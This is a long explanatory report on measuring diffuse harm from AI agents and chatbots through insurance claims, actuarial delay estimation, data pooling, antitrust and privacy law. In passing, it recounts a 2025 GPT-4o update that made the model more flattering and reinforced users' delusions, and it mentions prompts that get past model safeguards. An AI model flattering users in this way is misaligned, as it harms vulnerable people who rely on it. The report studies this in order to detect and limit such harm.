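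Nobody seems to have measured these delays for AI agents, but there are figures for fraud and medical malpractice. Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026) puts the typical time to detect a fraud at 12 months. Known losses for 2023 and 2024 are probably incomplete because of this delay, according to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025). Firms might find a bookkeeping agent's mistakes sooner, because the agent usually doesn't hide them as a fraudster would. But an owner who suspects nothing may not look until the annual accounts are due.

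In a study of 40,916 American doctors, summarised in ECRI's *Average Duration of Malpractice Claims, Common Contributing Factors* (2013), the average malpractice claim arrived 22.8 months after the incident and took another 20.3 months to resolve. *Time to Resolution* (2022), from the MPL Association, a trade group for malpractice insurers, gives a longer average of 4.6 years from incident to closure.

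Publication adds to the delay. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *2025 medical malpractice annual report* (2025) covers claims that closed in 2024, which had been open for an average of 27.1 months. It came out in September 2025, about nine to 20 months after those claims closed.

The two averages for closing a claim, plus a typical 14 months for publication, give a total of 57 to 69 months. On that timetable, an accounting error from January 2026 would appear in published statistics between autumn 2030 and autumn 2031. This could be too pessimistic, since businesses may claim faster than injured patients, but the laws on AI incidents set deadlines in days.

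The delay also distorts any comparison between claims and current use. Suppose the use of agents doubles every year and each claim arrives two years after the error. Claims in 2026 would then reflect the use of 2024, which was a quarter of the 2026 level, so dividing them by current use would make agents look four times as safe as they are. Allianz likewise warns that losses "tend to lag behind adoption". Its records may show few claims partly because some haven't arrived yet.

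### Fast and slow kinds of insurance

The delay depends heavily on the kind of insurance. The US Internal Revenue Service publishes estimates of how quickly insurers pay for each year's losses, because the timing affects insurers' taxes. The percentages below come from its *Rev. Proc. 2012-44* (2012), which used insurers' 2010 annual statements.

| Share of losses paid by the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
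|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the policyholder's car | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Private car liability | 43% | 72% | 85% | 96% |
| Other liability (claims-made) | 7% | 25% | 44% | 69% |
| Products liability (occurrence) | 7% | 17% | 28% | 54% |
| Medical malpractice (occurrence) | 1% | 4% | 12% | 42% |

An *occurrence* policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim arrives much later, while a *claims-made* policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. Accountants usually have claims-made policies, which fall under "other liability". The 7% is therefore measured from the year of the claim, and the time the client took to notice the mistake adds to the delay.

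These shares measure money, and expensive claims take longer to close. In Washington, paid claims that closed within a year of being reported to the insurer cost an average of $309,301, while those that took at least three years averaged $1.2 million. An analyst who counts claims will therefore see a larger share of them early than the table suggests.

Official statistics can be much older than the losses they are applied to. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2023-10* (2023) sets payment patterns for losses through 2026 based on annual statements for 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These patterns may be good enough for calculating tax, but they would be useless for detecting a change that agents caused.

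### Estimating the claims that haven't arrived

Insurers can't wait years to find out what they owe, so actuaries estimate it. Their estimate of losses that have happened but haven't been claimed yet is called *incurred but not reported*, or IBNR. Friedland's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* shows that at the end of 2007, IBNR made up 93% of the estimated cost of that year's losses under American occurrence policies for malpractice, compared with 2% for car damage.

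The most common way to estimate IBNR is the *chain-ladder method*, which assumes that new claims will arrive at the same pace as old ones did. The table is a hypothetical example that treats the figures for 2026 as complete and assumes that nobody claims after 36 months.

| Year of loss | Claims reported by 12 months | By 24 months | By 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 180 | 216 |
| 2025 | 150 | 270 | |
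| 2026 | 220 | | |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Between 12 and 24 months, claims for 2024 grew by a factor of 180 / 100 = 1.8. Claims for 2025 grew by 270 / 150, which is also 1.8.
2. Between 24 and 36 months, claims for 2024 grew by a factor of 216 / 180 = 1.2.
3. The 2025 losses still have one period of growth left, so the estimate is 270 × 1.2 = 324 claims.
4. The 2026 losses have two periods left, so the estimate is 220 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 475 claims.

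The insurer has received 220 of an estimated 475 claims for 2026, so the other 255 are incurred but not reported (IBNR). Without the IBNR claims, the totals for 2024, 2025 and 2026 would be 216, 270 and 220, and 2026 would look like an improvement on 2025. With them, the totals are 216, 324 and 475, an increase of about half each year.

The correction also magnifies random variation. A count of 220 typically varies by about 15 claims, and multiplying by 1.8 and 1.2 increases that to about 32. With a longer table, an actuary would average the growth factors over several years. Friedland notes that averaging more years gives a steadier factor, but recent years better reflect how claims arrive now.

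### Why the method fails for AI

An insurer that had just started tracking claims over AI agents would have only the first column of the table. It would have to borrow growth factors from another kind of insurance, and the choice could determine the result. The 220 claims would grow to 300 if claims over agents arrived quickly, with factors of 1.3 and 1.05, but to 825 if they arrived slowly, with factors of 2.5 and 1.5.

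Friedland cautions that borrowed patterns can mislead when policies, coding or legal precedents differ, and all of these differ for AI. Waiting for three years of data would help only if the pattern then stayed the same. Insurers are adding exclusions, courts have not settled basic questions about liability, and the agents keep changing, so a pattern from 2024 may not hold in 2027.

Publicity causes a different error when it persuades people to claim sooner. Suppose agents did no more harm in 2026 than in 2025, so the insurer will eventually receive 324 claims for each year, but news stories about faulty agents bring in 220 claims in the first 12 months instead of 150. The chain-ladder method still applies the usual growth factor of 2.16 and predicts 475 claims, which is 47% too high. The error would become visible during 2027, because claims for 2026 could grow by a factor of at most 324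 / 220, or about 1.5, but by then somebody might have restricted a harmless agent.

An actuary can look for this error sooner by checking older losses. News stories in 2026 would probably have led people with losses from 2025 to file claims sooner too, so those claims would have grown by more than the usual factor of 1.8. In the table they grew by 1.8, which makes a real increase in harm more likely. But the check wouldn't work if the stories were about an agent that firms only started using in 2026.

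Publicity can also prompt claims from people who otherwise wouldn't have made them, as happened after Merck withdrew rofecoxib. Those extra claims don't disappear later, so even a complete table of claims couldn't distinguish them from claims caused by extra harm.

Changes inside the insurer have a similar effect. One insurer in Friedland's examples introduced a new processing system and began settling claims faster. At the end of 2008 it had closed 27% of the claims reported for that year, compared with about 14% at the same stage for losses from 2002 to 2005. An actuary who applied the old growth factors to closed claims would get an estimate nearly twice the correct figure. Insurers that process claims with AI could easily cause the same overestimate.

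### Faster sources and what they give up

The simplest way to save time is to count claims when they arrive. The *first notice of loss* is the policyholder's first report to the insurer, and counting these reports avoids the wait for settlement, which can take about two years for a liability claim. But at that point the insurer may not know what caused the loss or how much it will cost, and many claims are never paid. In Washington, 52.3% of the malpractice claims closed from 2020 to 2024 ended without any payment to the patient.

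Suppose half of all notices lead to no payment and the bookkeeping agent affects only the other half. A 20% rise in paid claims then becomes a 10% rise in notices, and detecting it takes 784 expected notices among the agent's users instead of 196 expected paid claims. If users would normally send 392 notices a year, that takes two years. The 196 paid claims would take one year to arise and then, at Washington's pace, more than two years to settle. Counting notices would therefore still detect the rise about 15 months sooner, although it needs twice as many policy-years.

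Death records arrive much sooner than liability claims. *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025) compared weekly snapshots of the US death database with the final records for 2023.

| Cause of death | Available after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 16 weeks | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 85.3% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 7 weeks |
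| Suicide | 33.4% | 77.6% | 92.7% | 19 weeks |
| Drug overdose | 3.0% | 26.1% | 70.0% | 33 weeks |

Suicides and overdoses take longer to record because officials may need to investigate the scene, carry out an autopsy or wait for toxicology results. This delay is a problem for research on chatbots because most of the lawsuits allege suicide as the cause of death. Even after 19 weeks, 5% of suicides are still missing from the data, which is five times the 1% effect in the earlier example.

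*Nowcasting* corrects for missing records by estimating the current total from those that have arrived. Its simplest form is the chain-ladder method applied to weeks instead of years. If 3,104 suicides from one month are in the database eight weeks after they happened, and the database normally holds 77.6% of a month's suicides by then, the estimate is 3,104 / 0.776 = 4,000.

Any error in the assumed percentage carries over to the estimate. If medical examiners had become slightly faster and 80% of the records had arrived, there would be 3,200 records and the estimate would be 4,124, which is 3% too high. That error is three times as large as the chatbot effect. Reporting has sped up by more than this in practice. Cisewski and colleagues report that 83.9% of all American death records were available after 13 weeks in 2015, 94.6% in 2017 and about 99% in 2023. Analysts can't know the true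 pattern for a given year until officials finalise the data, typically 11 or 12 months after the year ends.

Emergency departments report faster still, usually within a day, but staff record a *suspected* suicide attempt before anyone has established what happened. A rise in these visits among teenagers, for example, could appear in the data within days. It couldn't show that a chatbot was responsible, but investigators could start looking for the cause while memories were fresh and chat histories were still available.

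### Claims that outlive the model

Trout and colleagues estimate that AI agents go through a full cycle of development, deployment and learning from use in about eight months, compared with about 10 years for cars. A wait of 57 months would cover about seven cycles. Some firms will keep an old version for longer, but claims from five years ago will mostly involve agents that nobody uses any more. Even in the replayed drug claims, an alarm took 13 to 39 months to appear, and those drugs didn't change in the meantime.

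A version that is in use only briefly can also produce only a limited number of claims. In the book of 196,000 policies, users of the bookkeeping agent would normally make 131 claims over eight months, and the agent would raise that to 157. Even if the insurer waited for all of those claims to arrive, it would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the rise. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because a discontinued version makes no new mistakes.

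Trout and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to keep actuarial models up to date. They write that AI data "depreciates in months rather than years", so an insurer with a private store of old claims won't keep its advantage for long. But they add that if developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, a hidden weakness has less time to build up losses. Their examples are security weaknesses that many agents share, such as a prompt that gets past every model's safeguards. They contrast these with toxic substances, which can injure people for decades before the claims arrive.

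When developers replace models quickly, each model does less damage, but old claims may be a poor guide to the next model. If bookkeeping agents add 500,000 errors a year, replacing them after eight months instead of five years limits the total to about 333,000 errors instead of 2.5 million. Replacement doesn't by itself correct a duplicate payment or a wrong tax return, or shorten the wait between the error and the resulting claim. A better agent might find its predecessor's mistakes when it goes through the books, which would bring the claims in sooner. An analyst who sorted claims by arrival date would then blame the new agent for them.

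The argument for fast replacement is weakest for harm that builds up slowly in users. Junior accountants who leave every reconciliation to an agent for three years will use four or five versions of it and get no practice doing reconciliations themselves. Comparing the versions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same people used all of them.

Harm from chatbots could build up in the same way. Trout and colleagues recall that in 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering, and withdrew it a week later after many users found that it reinforced delusions. The quick reversal probably prevented a lot of harm. But if milder flattery remains in every version, a person who talks to the chatbot daily for two years is exposed to it the whole time. To detect this kind of harm, analysts would need to measure each user's total use over several years and pay less attention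 to which version they used.

Slow harms are also an exception to the claim that data go out of date within months, because a five-year-old record of the harm is still relevant if its cause persists from one version of an agent to the next.

### Decisions that can wait

A signal that takes five years to appear comes too late to withdraw the version that caused the harm. The recall of 250,000 Bridgestone tyres made between 1998 and 2002 also came too late for most of them, since the company estimated that only 27,000 were still in service. For urgent decisions, developers and regulators need incident reports, tests and usage logs, even though these miss much of the diffuse harm.

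Late claims are more useful for rules that stay in force longer than any one model, such as an insurer's requirement that a person approve payments above a certain amount, or an accounting firm's policy on how much unassisted work its trainees should do. If firms that required approval had fewer claims through several generations of agents, that would be a good reason to keep the requirement for the next one. Late claims can also help insurers set aside enough money for old mistakes, and help courts and regulators decide who should compensate the people who lost money.

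Claims can also show whether faster evidence is reliable. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices partly on agents' test results, because these are available before any losses occur. Nuclear insurers once had to set prices with similarly little experience. They estimated about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the same period estimated one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had been roughly right.

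Insurers could check tests of AI agents in the same way. If the agents that did badly in tests in 2026 have caused more claims by 2031, insurers will have reason to rely on the same tests for the agents of 2031. But they would need to record now which agent version each policyholder uses and how it scored, because few firms will be able to reconstruct that five years later.

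## Who could pool the records, and what do privacy rules cost?

Even an insurer that recorded every agent's version would probably have too few claims to learn much from them. Suppose ten insurers of equal size share the 196,000 policies in the bookkeeping example. Each would expect about 20 claims a year from firms that use the agent, and the agent's 20% effect would add four. A count of 20 often varies by more than four at random, so each insurer would have only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the effect. If they combined their claims, they would have an 80% chance.

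Most of the ten insurers would find nothing working alone, so they would have to share their counts rather than their conclusions. Each insurer might need to send only four numbers: the claims and policy-years for firms that use the agent, and the same for firms that don't. Comparing firms of similar size and industry would require a finer breakdown. All ten insurers would also have to define a claim and a user in the same way.

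### Who could combine them

Statistical agents already collect claims from many insurers. Verisk's *Cyber Data Exchange* describes a service in which cyber insurers send their data to ISO, the organisation that wrote the standard AI exclusions. ISO combines the data, removes whatever would identify the source, and returns summaries to the contributing insurers.

Reinsurers see parts of many insurers' books. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers pass half of all cyber premiums on to reinsurers. A reinsurer that takes a fixed share of every policy could ask for data on every claim, but one that pays only when a loss exceeds $1 million would rarely hear about a $40,000 bookkeeping error.

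Regulators can compel insurers to contribute records. The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, lists what insurers must file about cyber cover, including the number of policies in force and the cost of defending claims. The policy count provides a denominator for claim rates, but these totals couldn't link a rise in claims to a particular AI agent.

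A research institute could collect more detail, as the Highway Loss Data Institute does for cars, but it would still depend on what insurers record. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* pools 10,402 claims, and its list of causes includes ransomware, phishing and "staff mistake" but has no entry for AI. An institute with a regulator's backing is probably the best choice, because it could ask detailed questions and insurers couldn't ignore them.

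### What anaesthetists learned from old claims

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patients' injuries. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes the profession's response. From 1984, volunteer anaesthetists visited insurers' offices, read the files of closed claims and filled in a standard form. The files often held hospital records, witness statements and expert reviews. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

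Pooling exposed a problem that individual insurers could easily have missed. The first 900 claims included 14 involving young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. By 1999, insurers had contributed an average of 114 claims each, which at the same rate would include about two such cases. The researchers suspected that standard resuscitation worked poorly under spinal anaesthesia and advised doctors to give adrenaline earlier.

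A larger pattern involved breathing problems, which accounted for 522 of the 1,541 claims in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990). Of those 522 patients, 85% died or suffered brain damage. Reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented 72% of the injuries. The society's standards committee considered these findings when it required *pulse oximeters*, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin. The claims were the only substantial national evidence at the time, though Cheney doesn't argue that the committee would have acted differently without them.

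### How much credit does pooling deserve?

Trout and colleagues report that the death rate among anaesthesia patients fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. They say the project and insurers owned by their policyholders are widely regarded as a major cause of the fall. The project probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

Some of the improvement must have had other causes. Oximeters were in clinical use by the mid-1980s, several years before the study of breathing problems appeared. The society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, when the project was two years old. Drugs, equipment and training also improved over the same decades.

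Death and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s. The claims alone can't show whether these injuries became less common, because the project didn't know how many anaesthetics the insured doctors had given. The share would also have fallen to 31% if claims for death and brain damage had stayed at 56 while other claims rose from 44 to 125. Cheney thinks a real decline is more likely, because anaesthetists' insurance premiums also fell.

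Severe injuries from inadequate ventilation, which monitors should help prevent, became less common in the claims, while injuries from difficulty inserting a breathing tube, which monitors shouldn't affect, stayed about as common. This is a more specific sign that monitoring worked, though Cheney warns that claims can suggest a cause but can't be used to test it.

Randomised trials haven't shown that oximeters save lives either. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review in which the devices reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67%. The review found no statistically significant effect on deaths, but none of the trials was large enough to detect one. If one patient in 10,000 died and oximeters halved that risk, a trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

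The project is therefore a good precedent for finding out how harm happens, but a weak one for measuring how much occurs. It also dealt with severe injuries that somebody had already blamed on an anaesthetist. Reading the files of 1,000 ordinary bookkeeping claims might reveal a mistake that one AI agent often makes, but only if the files named the agent.

When the claims didn't explain why children's hearts had stopped, the researchers helped set up a separate registry. Its 63 hospitals reported nearly 300 cases among more than a million anaesthetics, a rate of 2.7 per 10,000 for 1994 to 1997. An AI pool could work the same way, using claims to choose a question and then asking a smaller group of firms to count both the errors and how often the agents were used.

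### Seventy thousand cyber claims

Cyber insurers started pooling data much later. In June 2021, seven of them, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView to combine their data (Carrier Management, 2021). Six of the seven were among the ten largest cyber insurers in the US (Insurance Journal, *7 Major Cyber Insurers Form Company to Coordinate Cyber Analysis, Risk Mitigation*, 2021). Members share on a "give-to-get" basis, so an insurer has to contribute data to receive the results.

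Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed 69,683 of the pooled American claims, for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025. Half of the claims with a recorded loss cost more than $83,000, and a tenth cost more than $920,000. Attacks and faults that spread through shared software made up only 2% of claims, but their median cost was about $253,000. Such faults are the closest cyber equivalent to a defect in a widely used AI agent. A single insurer might have had too few claims of this kind to notice that they cost more.

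The data would be less useful for finding small losses. About 45% of the claims had no recorded loss, and for those the analysts knew only that the cost was below the deductible. The dataset also contains only claims, so it can show what an incident costs but not what share of insured firms had one.

Anonymity also made duplicate claims harder to identify. A large firm may buy several policies that pay one after another, so one attack can produce claims at several insurers. Verizon's analysts couldn't see the firms' names, so they used industry, revenue and description to guess which claims were duplicates, and found very few.

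There is no evidence yet that CyberAcuView's pool has reduced losses, as the anaesthesia project may have done. The median cost rose 80% between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose about 23%, though CyberAcuView is unlikely to have caused that increase.

### Does antitrust law allow pooling?

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, but Trout and colleagues argue that the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts American insurers when they pool claims data. They are right about claims data, though the exemption has limits that matter for AI.

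The U.S. Code (2023) applies the main antitrust laws to insurance "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". Because states regulate insurance, insurers are broadly exempt from these laws. The Congressional Research Service (2007) notes that the exemption covers only the "business of insurance" and doesn't protect boycotts. In 1993, the Supreme Court let states proceed with a case accusing insurers, reinsurers and ISO of using a boycott to force narrower liability policies on the market. Insurers could therefore share figures on AI losses, but agreeing to refuse business to anyone who covered AI would be risky.

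Health insurers now have a narrower exemption. The U.S. *Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act of 2020* (2021) removed most of the original exemption but still lets them collect and share "historical loss data". The Act defines this as information on claims paid or on money set aside for reported claims, so it wouldn't include records of which patients used a chatbot.

Developers' logs raise a similar problem. One of the tests the Supreme Court used in 1982 to decide what counts as the business of insurance was whether a practice involves only insurance companies. A pool that included OpenAI or Anthropic would have trouble meeting that test. Ordinary antitrust law wouldn't necessarily forbid it, since courts usually weigh the benefits of sharing information against the harm to competition. But the members would need legal advice, and even CyberAcuView promised "strict antitrust review".

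The European Union had a specific exemption from competition law for insurers' joint loss statistics until 2017. Insurers there must now judge for themselves whether a data pool complies.

### Competition and secrecy

Trout and colleagues think competition is the real barrier to pooling records. An insurer that knows more than its rivals about a new risk can set more accurate prices, and it loses that advantage if it shares what it knows. Trout and colleagues respond to this problem by pointing out that AI data soon go out of date, but an insurer may be most reluctant to share this year's claims if they will be worthless next year.

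Large insurers also gain less from sharing than small ones. With a usage flag, an insurer with 100,000 policies could detect a rise in claims of at least 28% among the bookkeeping agent's users, while one with 10,000 policies could detect only a rise of at least about 89%. Joining the pool of 196,000 policies would lower both thresholds to 20%. Yet large companies founded CyberAcuView, so this obstacle can be overcome.

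A more serious difficulty is that insurers may want to keep damaging facts confidential, because disclosure could help the other side when they defend a policyholder in court. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits. They conclude that only governments can fix this, by requiring disclosure or changing liability law.

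The anaesthesia project found a partial solution. It used only closed claims and removed every detail that could link a record to a doctor, hospital or insurer. But claims typically entered the database five years after the injury, and nobody could go back to the original file to answer a new question. For AI agents, removing the product's name as well would make the pool almost useless.

### What privacy law allows

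Data about firms are easier to share than data about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover data about companies, but it does cover data about sole traders and any clients named in a claim file. A pool of bookkeeping claims could work without those names.

Chatbots are much harder to study because the most useful step, linking chat logs to hospital records, is also the most intrusive. The linked records would show what people asked a chatbot in private and what happened to them afterwards. A leak could expose a suicide attempt, an affair or an illness that somebody had hidden from an employer.

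In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them. Researchers can get records from these organisations in several ways:

- Patients can give written permission.
- An ethics or privacy board can waive that permission if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable.
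- Researchers can sign an agreement to receive a "limited data set", which keeps dates and postcodes but leaves out names, email addresses and account numbers.
- Organisations can freely share records that no longer identify anyone. The standard way to do this is to delete 18 kinds of detail, including every date more precise than a year.

Deleting the dates from the records would prevent researchers from checking whether a hospital visit came before or after a conversation. A limited data set can keep the dates but not names or email addresses, so someone has to match the patients to their chat accounts before those identifiers are removed.

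HIPAA generally doesn't apply to a developer's consumer chatbot. The developer is instead bound by its own privacy promises, general consumer law, and state laws such as Washington's, which usually requires consent before a company shares consumers' health data. A hospital could therefore have a board's approval to share its half of the data while the developer still needed its users' consent.

The GDPR covers hospitals, insurers and developers. It normally prohibits using health data, with exceptions for explicit consent and for scientific research that national or EU law permits. Researchers must collect no more than they need and, where possible, replace names with codes. Coded data still count as personal data for anyone who can reasonably identify the people. Member states write many of the detailed research rules, so a study that is routine in Denmark may need a different legal basis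 in Germany.

The GDPR and HIPAA treat the dead differently, which matters for research on suicide. The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, although member states can. HIPAA protects health records for 50 years after a death, but lets researchers use them without permission for studies of people who have died. Records of the dead alone wouldn't be enough to measure the risk from chatbots, because researchers would also need to know how many similar people used one and survived.

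A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space, will let national bodies give researchers access to health records and reimbursement claims inside secure computer systems, mostly from March 2029. People will be able to opt out, and nobody may use the data to raise a person's premiums or refuse them insurance. The law probably won't make developers supply ordinary chat logs.

Consent is the simplest legal route in both places, but it can require asking many more people than end up in the study. A study of 62,000 psychiatric patients could detect a 10% rise in suicide attempts, but researchers would have to ask 310,000 people to take part if one in five agreed.

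### Keeping the data where they are

Sentinel protects patients' privacy by collecting only summaries from insurers. This works because each insurer has records of both a patient's prescriptions and their hospital bills. With chatbots, the developer has records of who used the product and the hospital has records of who fell ill, so neither could do the analysis alone.

A trusted third party could join the two sets of records. The developer and the hospital would each send it names and birth dates, with a random code for each person but no chats or diagnoses. The third party would match the codes that belong to the same person. Researchers would then receive the chats and diagnoses under new codes, without the names. The third party would still learn which patients used the chatbot, so it would need strong legal and technical controls.

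Matching also causes errors, because people use nicknames and share accounts. Suppose the same method linked firms to the bookkeeping agent, and a fifth of the firms it identified as users did not use it. Claims in that group would be 16% higher instead of 20%, and detecting the rise would take 306 expected claims instead of 196.

Summaries can reveal individuals too. If a table shows one suicide attempt in a small town, neighbours may know whose it was. The agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, therefore hides counts from one to ten. Sometimes the publisher has to hide a second entry as well, because readers could otherwise work out the first by subtraction. If a table gives a total of 42 and two of its three entries are 25 and 12, the hidden entry must be 5.

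This rule would be particularly damaging if each holder applied it before pooling. If ten insurers each had five claims under a certain cause code, all ten would hide their counts, and a total of 50 would disappear. The pool should add the counts first and then suppress any small totals.

### Adding noise on purpose

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to published figures to limit how much anyone can learn from one person's record. Adding or removing that record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.105, so one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

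For a simple count, one person changes the answer by at most 1. The usual method adds noise from a *Laplace distribution* centered at zero with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1, however large the count is.

| Count | True value | Typical variation by chance | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US suicides in 2024 | 48,824 | 221 | 14 |
| Expected claims from the bookkeeping agent's users | 196 | 14 | 14 |
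| Cases in one small town | 5 | 2 | 14 |

The noise makes almost no difference to the national total. In the small town, the published figure would fall between −25 and 35 about 95% of the time, and would be negative about 30% of the time.

The noise has an intermediate effect on the bookkeeping claims. It doubles the variance of the count, which cuts the chance of detecting the agent's effect from 80% to about 50%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 319 expected claims instead of 196. If each of the ten insurers added its own noise before sharing, the requirement would rise to about 730. Trusting one organisation to combine the true counts and add noise once would therefore require less than half as many expected claims.

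Each answer also gets noisier as analysts ask more questions under a fixed total ε. If they asked ten questions about the same claims and kept the total at 0.1, each answer would get an ε of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 141. A search of 1,000 cause codes for an unexpected harm might reveal very little, unless each claim appeared under only one code.

An ε of 0.1 is strict. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1.4, which would barely affect the bookkeeping test. The US Census Bureau allowed a total ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data. A pool could reasonably use a higher ε for firms' bookkeeping losses than for patients' suicide attempts.

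Each of these methods leaves a gap, so a chatbot study would probably need several. A third party could link the records, and researchers could analyse them inside a secure system that releases only large counts or counts with added noise.

### The smallest useful record

Trout and colleagues say a shared database of AI incidents should contain, among other things, a short description of each incident, the underlying model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the causes, the dates and any available logs. These records would help explain individual failures, but they don't cover firms that used the same agent without trouble. The database would therefore lack the denominator needed to calculate incident rates, as the public incident databases do.

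To detect diffuse harm, a pool needs a record for every policy as well as every claim, but it could leave out the descriptions and logs.

| Record | Minimum contents |
|---|---|
| Every policy | Random policy number, dates of cover, industry, size band, region |
| AI use under that policy | Yes, no or unknown; product and version; dates of use; approximate volume, such as invoices a month |
| Every claim, including rejected ones | Policy number; dates of the error, the report and closure; cause; amounts claimed and paid |
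| AI's part in the loss | Yes, no, unknown or not asked |

The usage fields matter more than the last field because an insurer can ask every customer about AI use when it sells the policy, before anyone has reason to suspect AI. The records need a separate "not asked" entry because a blank could otherwise be mistaken for evidence that AI wasn't involved.

Firms that don't know which model their software used could report the product's name and the dates, and the product's maker could later supply a list of which model ran when. Firms could report volume as a rough band, since even "under 1,000 invoices a month" would separate light users from heavy ones.

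Reviewers of Trout and colleagues' report objected that agents do so many kinds of work that a form detailed enough to be useful may be too much trouble to complete. The report suggests general categories of failure that apply in every industry. The best way for insurers to keep the form short may be to start with one profession, such as accountants, and one unit of use.

### Schemes so far

As of early December 2026, no insurance pool linking AI usage to claims appears to have started. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers and reinsurers build a shared database modelled on CyberAcuView. They also want the US standards agency NIST to consider a voluntary, anonymous database similar to NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. They leave the reporting form to a future paper. Some large brokers already run information-sharing programmes, but plans for a US centre to share information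 about AI threats to critical infrastructure appear to have stalled.

CyberAcuView took about five years from its founding to produce its study with Verizon, even though cyber insurers already had categories for ransomware and phishing. An AI pool that began in 2027 and took as long would publish its first large study in about 2032.
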